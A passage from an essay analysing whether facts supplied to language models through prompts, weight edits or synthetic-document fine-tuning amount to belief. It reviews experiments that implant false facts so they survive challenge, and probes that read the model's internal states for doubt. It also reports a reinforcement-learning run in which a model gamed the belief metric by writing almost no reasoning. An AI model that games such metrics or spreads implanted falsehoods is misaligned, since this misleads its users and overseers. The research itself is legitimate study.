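Fine-tuning doesn't always do this kind of damage. The same networks easily learned to write out the middle step of ordinary two-hop questions with 100% accuracy. Yamin and colleagues suspect that training a model to override its memory makes it forget more than other training does. When they mixed the counterfactual questions into the original training instead, accuracy approached 100% even on the hardest type of question for the network. So a network can learn to override facts selectively, but this seems difficult to teach after the original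 training.

The small networks relied too much on the premise, while GPT-4o and GPT-5 relied on it too little. Yamin and colleagues attribute this to the later training of commercial models, which rewards sticking to the facts.

### Interference or lost help

A model may do worse on a false premise even if its stored knowledge doesn't interfere, because it can no longer fall back on that knowledge when it fails to work out an answer from the text. Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026), in *CRiT-QA*, rewrote the documents behind a set of multi-hop questions so that every intermediate answer was fictional. Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of exactly correct answers fell from 59.1% to 50.9%, although the documents contained everything it needed. Some of this drop may come from interference, but the model may also have answered some of the questions from memory when the documents were unaltered.

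A better comparison is with a premise about something that has no strong associations. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, makes it by adapting the Stroop test, in which people are slow to name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. One prompt defines "doctor" as "forest" and asks for a word related to "doctor". The definition calls for "forest", while the usual meaning suggests "hospital". A control prompt gives the same definition to a word with weak associations, such as "class". For each prompt, Wang computes

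S = log P(forest) − log P(hospital),

and measures interference as Δ, the average S for the control words minus S for "doctor".

With Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, S was 16.64 for the control words and 8.03 for "doctor", so Δ was 8.61. The model still followed the definition, giving "forest" about 3,000 times (e^8.03) the probability of "hospital", but with the control words the ratio was about 17 million. All 11 open models in the study showed interference, with averages from 1.31 to 2.71, so the familiar meaning reduced the ratio by a factor of about 4 to 15. In most types of redefinition, interference was greater when the old association was stronger. Larger models generally showed less interference.

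A stored association can therefore still affect a model's probabilities after the model has accepted a new definition. These models have at most 9 billion weights, though, and none was tested on inferences of more than one step.

*MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) tested nine more recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 100 Wikipedia introductions to famous topics. When the names, dates and numbers were replaced with invented ones and the structure of the text was kept, Claude's accuracy fell from 95.7% to 92.3%. This drop comes from lost familiarity, because a text about invented people doesn't contradict anything the model has stored. When only some details were replaced, real people and places appeared alongside false facts. Accuracy was lowest when about half the details were replaced, and partly recovered as the texts became wholly invented. The extra loss in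 the mixed texts looks like interference from stored knowledge, although a half-changed text may also just be more confusing.

More reasoning did not close the gap between invented and real texts. GPT-OSS-20B did 3.1 points worse on invented texts at low reasoning effort and 4.4 points worse at high effort.

Tighidet and colleagues also checked whether models simply recalled the original fact. On reasoning questions about the invented texts, only 1.0–3.2% of wrong answers matched the real-world answer. This is evidence against simple recall as the cause of the errors, but a model that has just read about an invented space programme would be unlikely to mention Apollo anyway. The same count for the mixed texts would be more informative.

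Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025), in *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, come closer to separating the difficulty of the inference from the effect of the conflict. They gave 11 models reasoning problems from six datasets and told them to use only the stated premises. Accuracy averaged 72% when the content agreed with common knowledge and 58% when it didn't. The gap did not widen much with longer arguments on the researchers' own logic problems, so the models were probably not just losing track of the argument. The gap exceeded 30 percentage points on two forms of argument that involve negation.

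The researchers then had the models answer whether the conclusion was true in reality before judging whether it followed. This cut the average gap from 14 points to 7 and raised overall accuracy by 4 points. The extra question adds no premise or step to the argument, so the models must already have been able to make at least some of the inferences they got wrong. Joishy and colleagues compare these errors to belief bias in people, who also tend to reject valid arguments for conclusions they find unbelievable. Because people make this error too, it is weak evidence that a fact in the prompt falls short of belief.

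### Rules that contradict common sense

Larger failures appear when a model has to act on a strange premise for many steps. *Code over Words* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, in which players change the rules by rearranging words on the board. Normally, "Wall is Stop" makes walls block the way. If the player changes it to "Wall is You", the player controls the walls. The researchers call a model's tendency to keep treating walls as obstacles after this change "semantic inertia".

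They first took the probability of the move that the rules implied and subtracted the probability of the move that the usual meaning suggested. For Llama-3-70B, the difference was −0.18 when the prompt stated the rules in plain English, so the model favoured the usual meaning, and more strongly than the 8-billion-weight version did. When the prompt stated the rules as code, the difference was +0.29, so the model favoured the move that the rules implied.

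They then had models and people solve whole puzzles, with 45 levels of each type. The table shows the percentage solved.

| Player | Rules fit common sense | Rules contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, choosing moves directly | 57.8 | 13.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, writing a program to solve the level | 68.9 | 31.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, choosing moves directly | 62.2 | 13.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, writing a program to solve the level | 71.1 | 31.1 |
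| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on pairs of contradictory rules | 93.3 | 75.6 |
| People who had watched a tutorial | 95.6 | 82.2 |

People did 13 points worse on the strange rules, while Claude and Gemini did more than 40 points worse when they chose moves directly. Stored meanings may not explain all of the models' larger drop, since levels with strange rules may also need more complicated plans. A version with made-up objects in place of walls and lava would help settle this. The fine-tuned Qwen model had an advantage because it only had to write the rules as a program, and a conventional search program then found the moves.

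The contrast between English and code somewhat supports the format view, because the same rule had more influence in one form than in the other even though both were given in the prompt. The evidence on model size is mixed. Wang found less interference in larger models, but larger Llama-3 models did worse when the rules were in English.

### Real updates

Most of these experiments ask a model to reason from something false. Models can do much better with true updates. *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* first identifies the facts a model lacks and then supplies them along with a multi-step question. On questions from Wikidata, GPT-4.1-mini was right 49.8% of the time without the new facts. With them, o4-mini, a reasoning model that the paper treats as having the same knowledge, was right 93.8% of the time. Qwen-3 8B rose from 26.8% to 91.6% with the facts in its prompt, but only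 to 28.4% after fine-tuning on them. Llama-3.2 11B hardly benefited from the prompt at all, so the skill is far from universal. (Some of the supplied facts were probably ones the models had never learned, in which case there was no conflict.)

Whether models accept a claim that contradicts their stored knowledge also depends on how the prompt supports it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two older studies that seemed to disagree. One swapped a name in a passage, and models kept their stored answer 47% of the time. The other supplied a fluent passage supporting the new answer, and models followed the prompt 96% of the time. The paper attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence. If that is right, and if fluent writing counts as better evidence, models were doing roughly what Helton requires of a believer.

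Models can also rely too much on the prompt. The same paper reports that GPT-5.2's accuracy on tasks that call for stored knowledge fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the prompt contained a plausible contradiction. *Task Matters* (2025) likewise found that contradictions hurt performance most on tasks that depend heavily on knowledge, and little on tasks that need almost none. So recent models don't generally favor stored knowledge over the prompt, and a model that disregards one premise may rely too much on another.

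### Undoing a contextual fact

Even when a model follows its prompt, the old fact remains in the weights. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *How to Make LLMs Forget*, looked for a way to bring it back while the new fact was still in the prompt. They edited facts with IKE, the method that adds worked examples to the prompt, and placed a "reversal token" between the edit and the question. This token is a list of numbers that the model processes like a word, although it corresponds to no real word. They tuned it to minimize

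L = KL(P_r ‖ P_o) + KL(P_n ‖ P_o).

P_o is the model's probability distribution over the next token given only the question. P_r is the distribution given the edit, the reversal token and the question, and P_n is the distribution given only the reversal token and the question. KL measures how far one distribution is from another, and is zero when they match. The first term trains the token to cancel the edit, and the second trains it to leave the model's predictions unchanged when there is no edit.

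Without tuned tokens, an edited GPT-J gave its original answer 2.2% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B did so 0.6% of the time. With ten tuned tokens, the rates rose to an average of 82.5% and 84.4%, and a single token was almost as effective. In GPT-J and the older GPT-2 XL, the ordinary marker for the start of a new text also reversed most edits. This suggests that the tokens work by making the model treat what came before as a separate text.

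This is weak evidence that facts in the prompt stay isolated. The weights never changed, so deleting the edit from the prompt would have restored every original answer. The reversal tokens similarly make the model disregard the new fact, which reveals little about how widely the model would otherwise have used it. The experiment also tested only single facts, not their consequences.

While the edit in the prompt was working, over 60% of GPT-J's original answers were still among its ten most likely next tokens. After ROME edits, He and colleagues found a similar result, with 46% still in the top ten. The new fact doesn't fully displace the old one in either case, so this doesn't make contextual facts less belief-like than edited ones.

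### Context that changes what a model does

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, found that context influenced models well beyond what the text itself said. They asked models for their views, let them debate or read at length, and then asked again. They also gave the models tasks in which each choice implied a view, such as picking a vegan restaurant. This table shows the percentage of views and choices that changed.

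| Model and activity | Stated views | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 after a debate | 54.7 | 40.6 |
| GPT-5 after another model tried to persuade it | 72.7 | 43.3 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet after a debate | 24.9 | 40.0 |
| Grok 4 after reading political texts | 27.2 | 23.3 |
| GPT-5 after doing its own research | 1.7 | 9.9 |

This counts against the idea that text in the prompt affects only the questions closest to it, since the choices were in a different form from the arguments. But the topics were moral, political and safety questions, where a model can change its answer without getting any fact wrong. In the debates, each model also had to argue for an assigned side, and it may have partly kept to that role in its later answers. The reading results avoid this problem, so they are better evidence that the content itself influenced the answers. But a political book can shift many answers in one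 direction without the model inferring any of them from a particular statement in it. Geng and colleagues therefore show that context can have broad effects, which is a weaker finding than inferential promiscuity.

### Separating a failed inference from a rejected premise

If a model says that the Eiffel Tower would still be in France, it may have refused to accept that Paris is in Italy, or it may have accepted this and failed to draw the conclusion. Only the second would suggest that the fact is isolated. A matched premise check could separate the two. It would put three questions to fresh copies of the same model, after confirming that it knows where the Eiffel Tower is and who heads the Italian government:

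1. Suppose Paris were in Italy. Which country would Paris be in?
2. Suppose Paris were in Italy. Who would head the government of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands?
3. Suppose there were a city called Nolvar in Italy, with a tower called the Velm Tower. Who would head the government of the country where the Velm Tower stands?

A model that fails the first question has rejected the premise. If it fails the third, it has trouble with this kind of inference even when the prompt doesn't contradict stored knowledge. If it passes both but fails the second, the likely cause is the conflict with stored knowledge, and many such failures would be good evidence of isolation. A model could pass the first question by copying "Italy", so passing shows only that it doesn't openly reject the premise.

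*Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* comes closest to such a test. It checks whether a model's written reasoning contains every fact the question needs, and whether the answer is right. On the Wikidata questions, o4-mini's reasoning contained all the facts 79.9% of the time, and in nearly all of those cases the answer was right too. But the last fact in each chain contains the answer, so a model that states all the facts is very unlikely to get the answer wrong. The result is therefore only weak evidence that the model's errors come from failing to use the supplied facts rather than from failing to draw inferences.

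On programming questions, where the new facts concerned changes to software libraries, o4-mini used all the facts 77.0% of the time but got only about half of those answers right. GPT-4.1-mini had almost the same success rate without any new facts in its prompt, so the errors probably came from the difficulty of the programming rather than from the conflict between the prompt and stored knowledge. A control like the Velm Tower question would test this.

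## Whether the model believes a fact in the prompt or only supposes it

To prove that there are infinitely many primes, a mathematician can start by assuming that there is a largest one. She reasons from this assumption as she would from a belief, combining it with what she knows about multiplication until she reaches a contradiction. She then drops the assumption, having never believed it.

So a supposition is also inferentially promiscuous while it lasts, and Stich's test doesn't distinguish it from a belief. Defenders of the weights view can therefore accept that models reason well from their prompts.

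### Supposition, pretence and acceptance

Stich later worked on a state of this kind himself. *A Cognitive Theory of Pretense*, which he wrote with Nichols, discusses an experiment by the psychologist Alan Leslie in which two-year-olds pretended to fill two toy cups. The experimenter turned one cup upside down, shook it and put it back. When he asked for the empty cup, the children pointed to that one, although both were empty. Adults draw such inferences too. In a small study by Nichols and Stich, a student playing a cashier charged $4.85 for an imaginary meal and correctly gave $15.15 in change from a toy $20 note.

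Nichols and Stich propose that people hold pretended premises in a separate mental workspace and reason from them with the same inference mechanism they use on their beliefs. The workspace also contains the person's beliefs, except those that conflict with the premises. They suggest that the mechanism that filters out the conflicting beliefs also revises our real beliefs when we learn something new. If so, someone who pretends that Paris is in Italy will put the Eiffel Tower in Italy and leave Lyon in France, just like someone who has come to believe it, and a benchmark of ripple effects would give both the same score.

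The difference appears outside the workspace. A child who pretends to phone her father on a banana doesn't later believe that she spoke to him, and the students all denied ever thinking they were really in a restaurant. Nichols and Stich call this cognitive quarantine. A pretence still affects behaviour while it lasts, since people walk about, write down imaginary orders and hand over change. On their theory, pretenders do these things because they really want to behave in a way that fits the story.

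*Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* (Bratman, 1992) describes acceptance, another state that guides action without being belief. Soter's *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief* gives the classic definition of acceptance as taking a proposition as a premise in practical deliberation and action. Bratman also distinguishes it from mere supposition and mere pretence. Practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept something in one context and not in another. A lawyer might plan a client's whole defence on the premise that he is innocent, but not rely on that premise when he asks her for a loan.

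Acceptance can be at least as integrated as belief. In *Believe It or Not: On Multiplying Classes of Belief-like States*, Thompson (2016) ranks mental states by Stich's two marks, access and inferential integration, and places acts of acceptance above ordinary beliefs on both. A high score for integration therefore can't show that a model believes a fact rather than accepting it for the purposes of a conversation.

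Belief also seems to need some commitment. A believer keeps the belief when the context changes, shows some resistance when people challenge it, and states it as her own view. None of these signs is decisive alone, since a debater can defend a position she rejects, and a timid person may drop a sincere belief as soon as someone disapproves.

An ordinary fact in the prompt plainly doesn't persist the way a belief should. However, Keeling and Street suggest that the believer is a character that exists only in one conversation. If so, there may be no later context for the belief to persist into. Experiments are more useful for finding out how a model responds when the fact is challenged, and whether it treats the fact as its own view.

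### Implanting false facts in three ways

Slocum and colleagues introduced the idea of belief depth in the most thorough experiment of this kind. They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. The facts had four levels of plausibility.

| Grade | Example | Conflict with stored knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Contradicts basic science or history |
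| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Contradicts technical knowledge |
| Before the training cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Contradicts reports of a recent event |
| After the training cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | None |

For each fact, the researchers wrote a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which it was true. This reduces the problem that many changes have no definite consequences, since the description can settle, for instance, whether a year would still be the same length if gravity followed an inverse cube law. They then implanted the fact in three ways:

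- For prompting, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 system prompts (text placed before the conversation), each meant to be as convincing as possible. The researchers used the most effective one.
- For AlphaEdit, they broke the description into single-sentence claims and edited each claim into the weights.
- For SDF, a language model wrote 40,000 documents consistent with the description, such as news articles, academic papers and textbook passages. The researchers fine-tuned Llama on these and on 40,000 ordinary web pages, which made it less likely to bring up the fact when it wasn't relevant.

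AlphaEdit was at a disadvantage because it is built to replace one short object with another. One of the false facts was that voters in Kansas had narrowly passed an amendment removing abortion protections. "The amendment passed by 52%–48%" is short enough to edit, but it doesn't identify the amendment, so the model couldn't connect it with the other claims. Adding the missing context made the sentence longer and made the representation of the subject, which the edit relies on, less distinct. AlphaEdit's results in this experiment are therefore weak evidence about edits to simple facts, some of which combined well with other knowledge in Shi's tests.

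### Using the fact in other tasks

Slocum and colleagues measured generality with three kinds of question. Suppose the implanted fact is that cakes bake best at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. In a downstream task, the model might have to write code for a smart oven. A question about causal implications might cover safety rules in commercial bakeries. A Fermi estimate, or rough calculation of an unknown quantity, might concern a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last and therefore on how hot they run. Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers excluded answers too ambiguous to classify.

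Prompting and SDF both did well on all three, apart from a weaker result for egregious facts in the downstream tasks. Even the fact about gravity affected answers to distantly related questions, such as how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. AlphaEdit mostly failed.

However, an answer can mention a fact without depending on it. One invented fact was that traders unconsciously prefer prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. The researchers asked each model to estimate how much universities in the north-eastern United States earn from courses that combine psychology with finance. The SDF model and the prompted model both cited the Fibonacci effect as a reason for the demand. The SDF model estimated $66 million, but the prompted model estimated $23 million, almost the same as the $23.4 million from the AlphaEdit model, which hadn't used the fact. This is only one published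 example, and such estimates vary a lot, but it suggests that a judge looking for consistency with the false fact could overestimate how much a model inferred from it.

SDF's good results might also come from recall rather than inference. Models that Slocum and colleagues trained on paraphrases of the description, instead of varied documents, did about as well on direct questions but much worse on the three tests of generality. The researchers conclude that varied documents force the model to integrate the fact with its existing knowledge. But some of the 40,000 varied documents probably also spell out consequences that the tests ask about, so the model might only be recalling them. Recall doesn't as easily explain why the model, trained only on English documents, gave the false answer just as often when asked in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean. The weight edits that Qin and colleagues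 studied mostly didn't carry over between languages.

### Keeping the fact under challenge

The researchers tested robustness by pressuring the model in several ways. In one test, they told it that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should "answer according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught". In another, they showed it a passage that assumed the false fact and asked what was wrong with the passage. In a third, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the fact for four turns, pointing out contradictions.

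Prompted models often gave up the fact. When told to answer from what it actually believed, the model prompted about Kansas correctly said that voters had rejected the amendment, while the SDF model repeated that it had passed by 52% to 48%. SDF models generally kept their facts in these tests, and in debates they often tried to convert their opponent. The exceptions were mostly egregiously false ones. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a passage stating it. The AlphaEdit models also did poorly when challenged.

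The prompted models used a fact in tasks several steps removed from it, but abandoned it when someone asked what they really thought. We would expect this if they were only supposing the fact, or accepting it for the purposes of the conversation. Acceptance may be the better description, because the models also relied on the fact in practical work such as designing trading software.

A prompted model still has the true fact in its weights, so it has an easy alternative that an SDF model, trained to give a different answer, lacks. This might make the comparison seem unfair, but the difference is also part of what separates supposing from believing. Someone who supposes that Paris is in Italy keeps the belief that it is in France and can return to it at any time.

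A better objection is that a system prompt is a poor source of evidence. When the researchers presented the same descriptions in different ways, system prompts changed models' answers least, and pages that seemed to come from a web search changed them most. The debates used only facts from system prompts, so facts from a source that the model treats as more reliable might hold up better.

Web evidence also helps to answer Helton's worry that a state nothing could change would not be a belief. When an SDF model's search returned a page describing the truth, the model became much less likely to give the implanted answer. For most kinds of fact, a page describing the false version moved the unedited model about as far from the truth, so this shift doesn't show that the implanted facts were especially shallow. Facts implanted by SDF seem about as open to this kind of evidence as the model's other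 knowledge.

In other respects, SDF models respond to reasons less well than a sensible believer would. When the researchers pointed out that an implanted fact contradicted something else the model knew, it usually found some vague way to keep both. Longer reasoning also had little effect. Qwen3-32B changed its position partway through its reasoning at most 10% of the time. The researchers stopped at about 1,200 tokens because the model only repeated itself beyond that, so this result may not hold for newer models that can make good use of much longer reasoning.

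### Models that pretend

Slocum and colleagues also compared SDF with pretence. They put a false description in the prompt of an unedited model and told the model to pretend that the description was true. The model did well on direct questions but poorly when told to scrutinize its reasoning. They then created situations in which a wrong answer would cause real harm. For subtle facts and recent events, the pretending model gave the false answer much less often than the SDF model did.

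This is a good way to tell pretence from belief. People pretending to be in a restaurant will eat imaginary food, but they won't swallow a real pill because it is medicine in the game, whereas someone who believed it was medicine might. It would be useful to repeat the test with a prompt that simply asserts the fact, because telling a model to pretend encourages it to stop when the consequences become real. If a model with an ordinary prompt also stopped relying on the fact then, this would be further evidence that it had only accepted the fact without believing it.

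A model can also learn during training to pretend that something is true without coming to believe it. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model on conversations that assumed a false fact, each beginning with an instruction to pretend the fact was true. When they later questioned the model without that instruction, it gave the true answer. They suggest that the training changed only how the model behaves when playing a role. This resembles the quarantine that Nichols and Stich describe. It also fits the finding by Sturgeon and colleagues that training on answers written in character leaves a model's representation of what is true largely unchanged.

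A plain warning didn't protect the model in the same way. Some of the training documents began with a notice that they were synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The model could recognize these documents as untrustworthy when asked, but training on them still implanted everything except the egregious facts about as well as before. Whether the documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none also made little difference. A person who read 40,000 articles labelled as false might half-remember their claims as true, but we wouldn't call that a reasonable way to form a belief. So SDF seems to produce the commitment that belief requires without much of the sensitivity to evidence that normally goes with it.

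### How the model represents an implanted fact

A model that stands by a fact when challenged may simply have learned to insist on it. Slocum and colleagues therefore trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to distinguish true from false statements about general knowledge, and then applied them to the implanted facts. After both prompting and SDF, the probes usually classified the implanted fact as true and the original fact as false, except when the implanted fact was egregious.

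This is some evidence against the claim that a prompted model only supposes what it reads, because the fact looked true in the model's internal representations as well as in its answers. It also seems to conflict with the results of Sturgeon and colleagues, whose role-playing prompts barely changed such representations. The difference may come from the prompts, since Sturgeon and colleagues told the model to play someone who held a view, while Slocum and colleagues gave it arguments that the view was correct.

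A stricter test on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B gave a different result. The researchers implanted 20 true facts and 20 false ones, then trained probes to separate true from false across these and 20 facts they had not implanted. They tested each probe on a fact left out of its training. The probes classified most of the implanted falsehoods as false. The only ones they misclassified had been implanted with SDF and were the most plausible. These were all the events after the training cutoff and three of the five before it.

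A probe might detect an implanted fact even if the model believes it. The researchers found that one of these probes relied on features that respond to hypothetical scenarios, so the model may partly represent implanted facts as it represents suppositions. But the probe also relied on features for how ordinary a text seems, and the synthetic documents contained unusually many words such as "surprising". It might therefore have responded to the documents' style rather than to any doubt about their content.

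### Training a model to trust part of its prompt

SDF needs a new round of training for each set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger tried to make a single model treat any fact between two "facts" tags in its prompt as its own knowledge. They generated about 10,000 false facts on 31 subjects, in the same four grades, and up to 500 documents about each. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write each document after seeing its fact between the tags. The training data also included true facts, so that the model wouldn't learn to take the tags as a sign of falsehood, and ordinary requests with the tags missing, empty or filled with something irrelevant.

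The main measure is the belief rate, which counts a response only if it acts on the fact and never mentions the tags or the prompt in the answer or the written reasoning. On simple questions about facts that had not appeared in training, the rate rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. The test facts came from the same generator as the training facts, which probably made them easier. On false claims from two public datasets, the rate rose from about 0.16 after training on 100 facts to about 0.6 after 4,000.

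On causal questions and Fermi estimates, the trained model often came close to models that had each learned the fact in question through SDF. In one example, the prompt dated Apple's founding to 1995, and the model calculated that the company was 28 years old in 2023. It wrote in its reasoning that it remembered the date.

The trained model was less committed to its facts than SDF models were. To measure this, Sutradhar and Roger asked each model whether the fact was accurate, then objected twice, the second time claiming to have checked authoritative references. The original model still asserted the fact at the end of 0.6% of conversations, and the trained model at the end of 47%. A further round of reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for using the fact without mentioning the prompt, raised this to 55%, still below the rate for SDF models.

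A conversation counted only if the model had endorsed the fact at the start, and an ordinary model will often say straight away that such a fact is wrong, so the original model's 0.6% doesn't mean that it always backed down. Holding out against these objections isn't always a virtue. The user says that evidence exists but gives none, and a reasonable believer might keep the belief but become less sure of it. A test that records only whether the model gives in would miss this.

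Still, the facts were in the prompt both times, and the increase from 0.6% to 47% came only from a change in how much the model trusted that part of the prompt. People likewise believe claims from a friend that they would only entertain from a stranger. So models may treat facts in the prompt as suppositions because of how they were trained to treat prompts, not because of anything about prompts in general.

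### Whether naming a source counts against belief

The original model's belief rate was low partly because it usually said where its facts came from. In a smaller test with 80 facts, it acted on the fact in 30% of its responses, mentioning the prompt in 22% and not in the other 8%. Under Sutradhar and Roger's definition, the 22% are failures. This suits their aim of making a model treat the fact like something it had learned in its original training, but these responses may not show a lack of belief.

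A model that writes "the provided facts state that" may believe the fact or may only be reporting it, since people cite sources in both cases. Someone who says that the trains are on strike, according to the radio, normally believes it and will make other plans. But a historian who writes that, according to the legend, the king slept under the mountain is reporting the claim without endorsing it. To tell which the model is doing, we would have to see what it does next, such as whether it relies on the fact when a mistake would have serious consequences.

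The measure penalizes a model most on the facts it has most reason to accept. The trained model scored lower than SDF models in every test of generality on events after the training cutoff, even though these events contradict nothing it has stored. Sutradhar and Roger explain that the model attributes the events to the prompt because it has no prior knowledge of them. A person who had just read about an event would also, correctly, attribute it to what they had read.

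Larger models may also be better at tracking where a fact came from. After similar training, the much larger Qwen3.6-27B acted on the fact about 90% of the time, but acted on it without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time. Sutradhar and Roger describe most of this behavior as following the tag. They may be right, but the figures would also fit a model that accepts the fact and tracks its source.

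For similar reasons, a response that doesn't mention the source of a fact is weak evidence that the model believes the fact. One of the published responses counted as belief answered a question that asked, "based on this account", how many years separated the founding of Facebook from the creation of Python. The question asks the model to reason within a story, so someone who only supposed the story was true would give the same answer.

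### Reading the model for signs of doubt

A model might learn not to mention the prompt without coming to believe what it contains, so Sutradhar and Roger also looked for signs of doubt in the model's internal states. They used a Jacobian lens, which estimates which words an internal state makes the model more likely to produce. At each token, they counted how many of the lens's ten highest-ranked words meant something like "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese.

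Right after the original model read the fact, this count averaged 0.534 for false facts and 0.007 for true ones. In the model trained on tagged facts, the averages were 0.013 and 0.010, so the count no longer gave any sign that the model distinguished them. An SDF model scored 0.006 on the fact it had learned, but 0.324 on facts other SDF models had learned.

These readings fit belief, but they would also fit some kinds of acceptance, since a lawyer absorbed in planning a defence may not be thinking about whether her client is guilty. The training also lowered the count for false statements in the prompt but outside the tags, from 1.74 to between 0.31 and 0.34, so it may have made the model less critical of its prompt in general. If a low count reflected firm belief, facts with lower counts should survive objections more often. The count had almost no relation to whether a fact survived in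 the model without reinforcement learning, and a moderate relation after reinforcement learning.

Sutradhar and Roger warn that the reinforcement learning makes their main measure harder to trust. It rewarded almost exactly what the belief rate counts, so the model may have learned to stop mentioning the prompt without changing what it believes. Some of their failed attempts show how easily this can happen. At a higher learning rate, the model reached a perfect belief rate of 1.0 by writing almost no reasoning, so it had nowhere to mention the prompt. An earlier reward gave credit to responses that referred to the prompt indirectly. The belief rate reached 0.95 under that reward, but on direct questions 78–93% of the responses that acted on the fact cited the prompt.

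The same problem would affect any sign of belief that a developer could reward. A model trained to win debates about a fact would do well on the debate test whether or not it believed the fact. Tests that played no part in the training therefore give stronger evidence, and the lens readings have at least this advantage.

### A side effect on what models take to be real

SDF's stronger commitment has a drawback. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether things were real or fictional, and recorded the probability each model gave to "real". Some of the fictional things were famous, such as Hogwarts. The researchers made up others, such as a mineral called orrenite and the Ondari River. Separation is the average probability for real things minus the average for fictional ones, so 1 would be perfect. The SDF figures are averages over 25 models, each trained on a single false fact.

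| Model | Separation from famous fiction | Separation from made-up names | Probability that made-up things are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.992 | 0.938 | 0.008 |
| SDF | 0.925 | 0.620 | 0.343 |
| Trained on tagged facts | 0.985 | 0.842 | 0.116 |

After learning one false fact through SDF, the models gave made-up things about a one in three chance of being real, though they were as confident as before about real things. An inverse cube law of gravity does not imply that there is an Ondari River, so this is not a ripple effect of the fact itself.

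The documents may be responsible, because they treat invented researchers, institutes and studies as real, and a model trained on thousands of them may learn that unfamiliar names usually refer to something real. A person who read them might learn this too. But people can usually pick up one false belief without becoming more credulous about unrelated things, and SDF, at least as Sutradhar and Roger applied it, did not change the models that selectively.

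## How much integration belief requires

Most of the tests so far penalise a model that can repeat a fact but misses what follows from it. According to one version of the sceptical view, people miss such consequences all the time and still have beliefs. If that is right, an edited fact could be as much a belief as many of ours, even if the model infers only some of its consequences.

### One map or several

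The philosopher David Lewis wrote in 1982 that he once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs can't all be true. In *Fragmented Models of Belief*, Egan imagines how Lewis would behave if he held them. When someone asks him which way is north, Lewis points across the street if he is on it and along the track if he is on the train. Wherever he is, he says that the street and the track are parallel.

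Egan argues that a single inconsistent set of beliefs wouldn't explain Lewis's behaviour, because Lewis never acts as if Princeton had an impossible shape. He acts on one consistent picture of the town when he is on the street and on another when he is on the train. Egan borrows the philosopher Seth Yalcin's comparison of a person's beliefs to an atlas rather than a single map, with different pages for different situations.

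Egan's other examples are more ordinary. Lucille can't name the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music*, but when someone asks whether it was Gretl, she says yes. A friend of Egan's was watching television when the power went out, and went upstairs to check email on the computer instead, despite knowing that the computer needed electricity.

Some model failures look much like these. Like Lucille, Lin and colleagues' models could recognize a name they couldn't recall. The edited GPT-2 resembles Lewis, since it gave different locations for the Eiffel Tower depending on how the prompt approached the subject.

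But Egan warns that if we can divide a mind as finely as we like, we can fit fragments to any behaviour, and they will only redescribe it. A fragment explains behaviour only if it covers a fair range of situations that we can specify in advance and the person reasons sensibly within it. For example, if a fragment guides Lewis on the northbound train, he should also expect the evening sun on his left.

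Some edits pass this test better than others. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL generated a fairly coherent account of his medical career when the prompt named him. After the edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio Syrian, models generated contradictory statements about whether he was a citizen of Syria.

In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel instead treats cases like these as in between believing and not believing. Ben reads an email saying that the bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month, and immediately realizes that he needs another route. But he still drives towards the bridge the next two mornings. Schwitzgebel thinks it isn't quite right to say that Ben believes the bridge is closed, or that he doesn't, because "believes" is a vague word, like "tall". He compares Ben to a computer that crashes only after a print job. Saying when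 the computer crashes is more informative than arguing about whether to call it stable.

This disagreement affects how we classify an edited fact. If a model uses the fact well in only one kind of situation, then on Egan's approach it can still be a full belief within one fragment, while Schwitzgebel would more likely call it an in-between case. Neither requires a believer to draw every consequence of a belief.

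### How often people combine two facts

Examples don't show how common such lapses are. Varga and Bauer (2017), in *Young adults self-derive and retain new factual knowledge through memory integration*, measured something close to two-hop reasoning in people. Students read a long list of obscure but true sentences, one word at a time. They read, a few sentences apart, that a popular sculpture made from a urinal is called *Fountain* and that Duchamp's best-known work is called *Fountain*. Nobody told them that any of the sentences were related. After a short break, they had to complete the sentence "Duchamp's most popular work consisted of a…".

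In the larger of two experiments, 117 students completed 50% of such sentences correctly on average, with individual scores from 3% to 93%. In the smaller experiment, students did much worse on control questions for which they had seen only one sentence of the pair, so most of the right answers probably came from combining the two facts. Of the 78 students whom Varga and Bauer asked afterwards, 62% had noticed that some facts were related, and those students tended to score higher.

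Later results are similar. *Neural substrates of knowledge integration* (Zhang, Lochner and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of task to study brain stimulation, which made no significant difference to average scores. The two groups given only sham stimulation averaged 12.4 and 14.4 right answers out of 30 (41% and 48%). In the first experiment, people who noticed the pairs averaged 16.3 right answers and the others averaged 11.5.

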